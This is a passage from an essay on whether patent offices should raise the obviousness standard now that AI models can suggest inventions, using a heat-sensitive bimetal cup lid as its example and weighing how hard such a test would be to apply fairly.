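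The argument for a higher standard is strong in principle. If any lid maker can get the bimetal design by typing one question, the public gains little from granting someone a 20-year monopoly on it. A higher standard would also discourage mass filing by making refusals more likely.

The test would be very hard to apply consistently. Abbott suggests asking whether a standard machine could reproduce the invention with sufficient ease, but the answer depends on the model, the prompt and the number of attempts. Suppose the bimetal lid appears in 3 percent of a model's answers to "design a cup that never burns anyone". The chance of seeing it at least once is 26 percent in ten attempts and 95 percent in 100. If the examiner, who has read the application, instead asks for "a vent that opens with heat-sensitive metal", the lid might appear nearly every time.

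The office would also need a model trained before the filing date, because a newer one's training data might include the published application. It could keep old open-weight models and run each one with fixed prompts for a fixed number of attempts. That would make the results repeatable, but applicants could run the same model and file only the inventions it did not suggest. A company with a stronger private model could produce thousands of these. The test would then favour whoever had the best AI, unless the office's model was nearly as good.

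Even human inventors who never used AI would lose patents, because the test concerns the invention and not how someone came up with it. The cup inventor might spend a year in her workshop and be refused because a model could have suggested the same lid in seconds. If that suggestion was enough to build a working lid, the refusal would be fair to her competitors. But if it left out the thickness of the strip and how to stop it sticking, her year of testing gave the public information that the suggestion lacked. An examiner should then consider whether those details were also obvious, which takes careful work that examiners already have too little time for.
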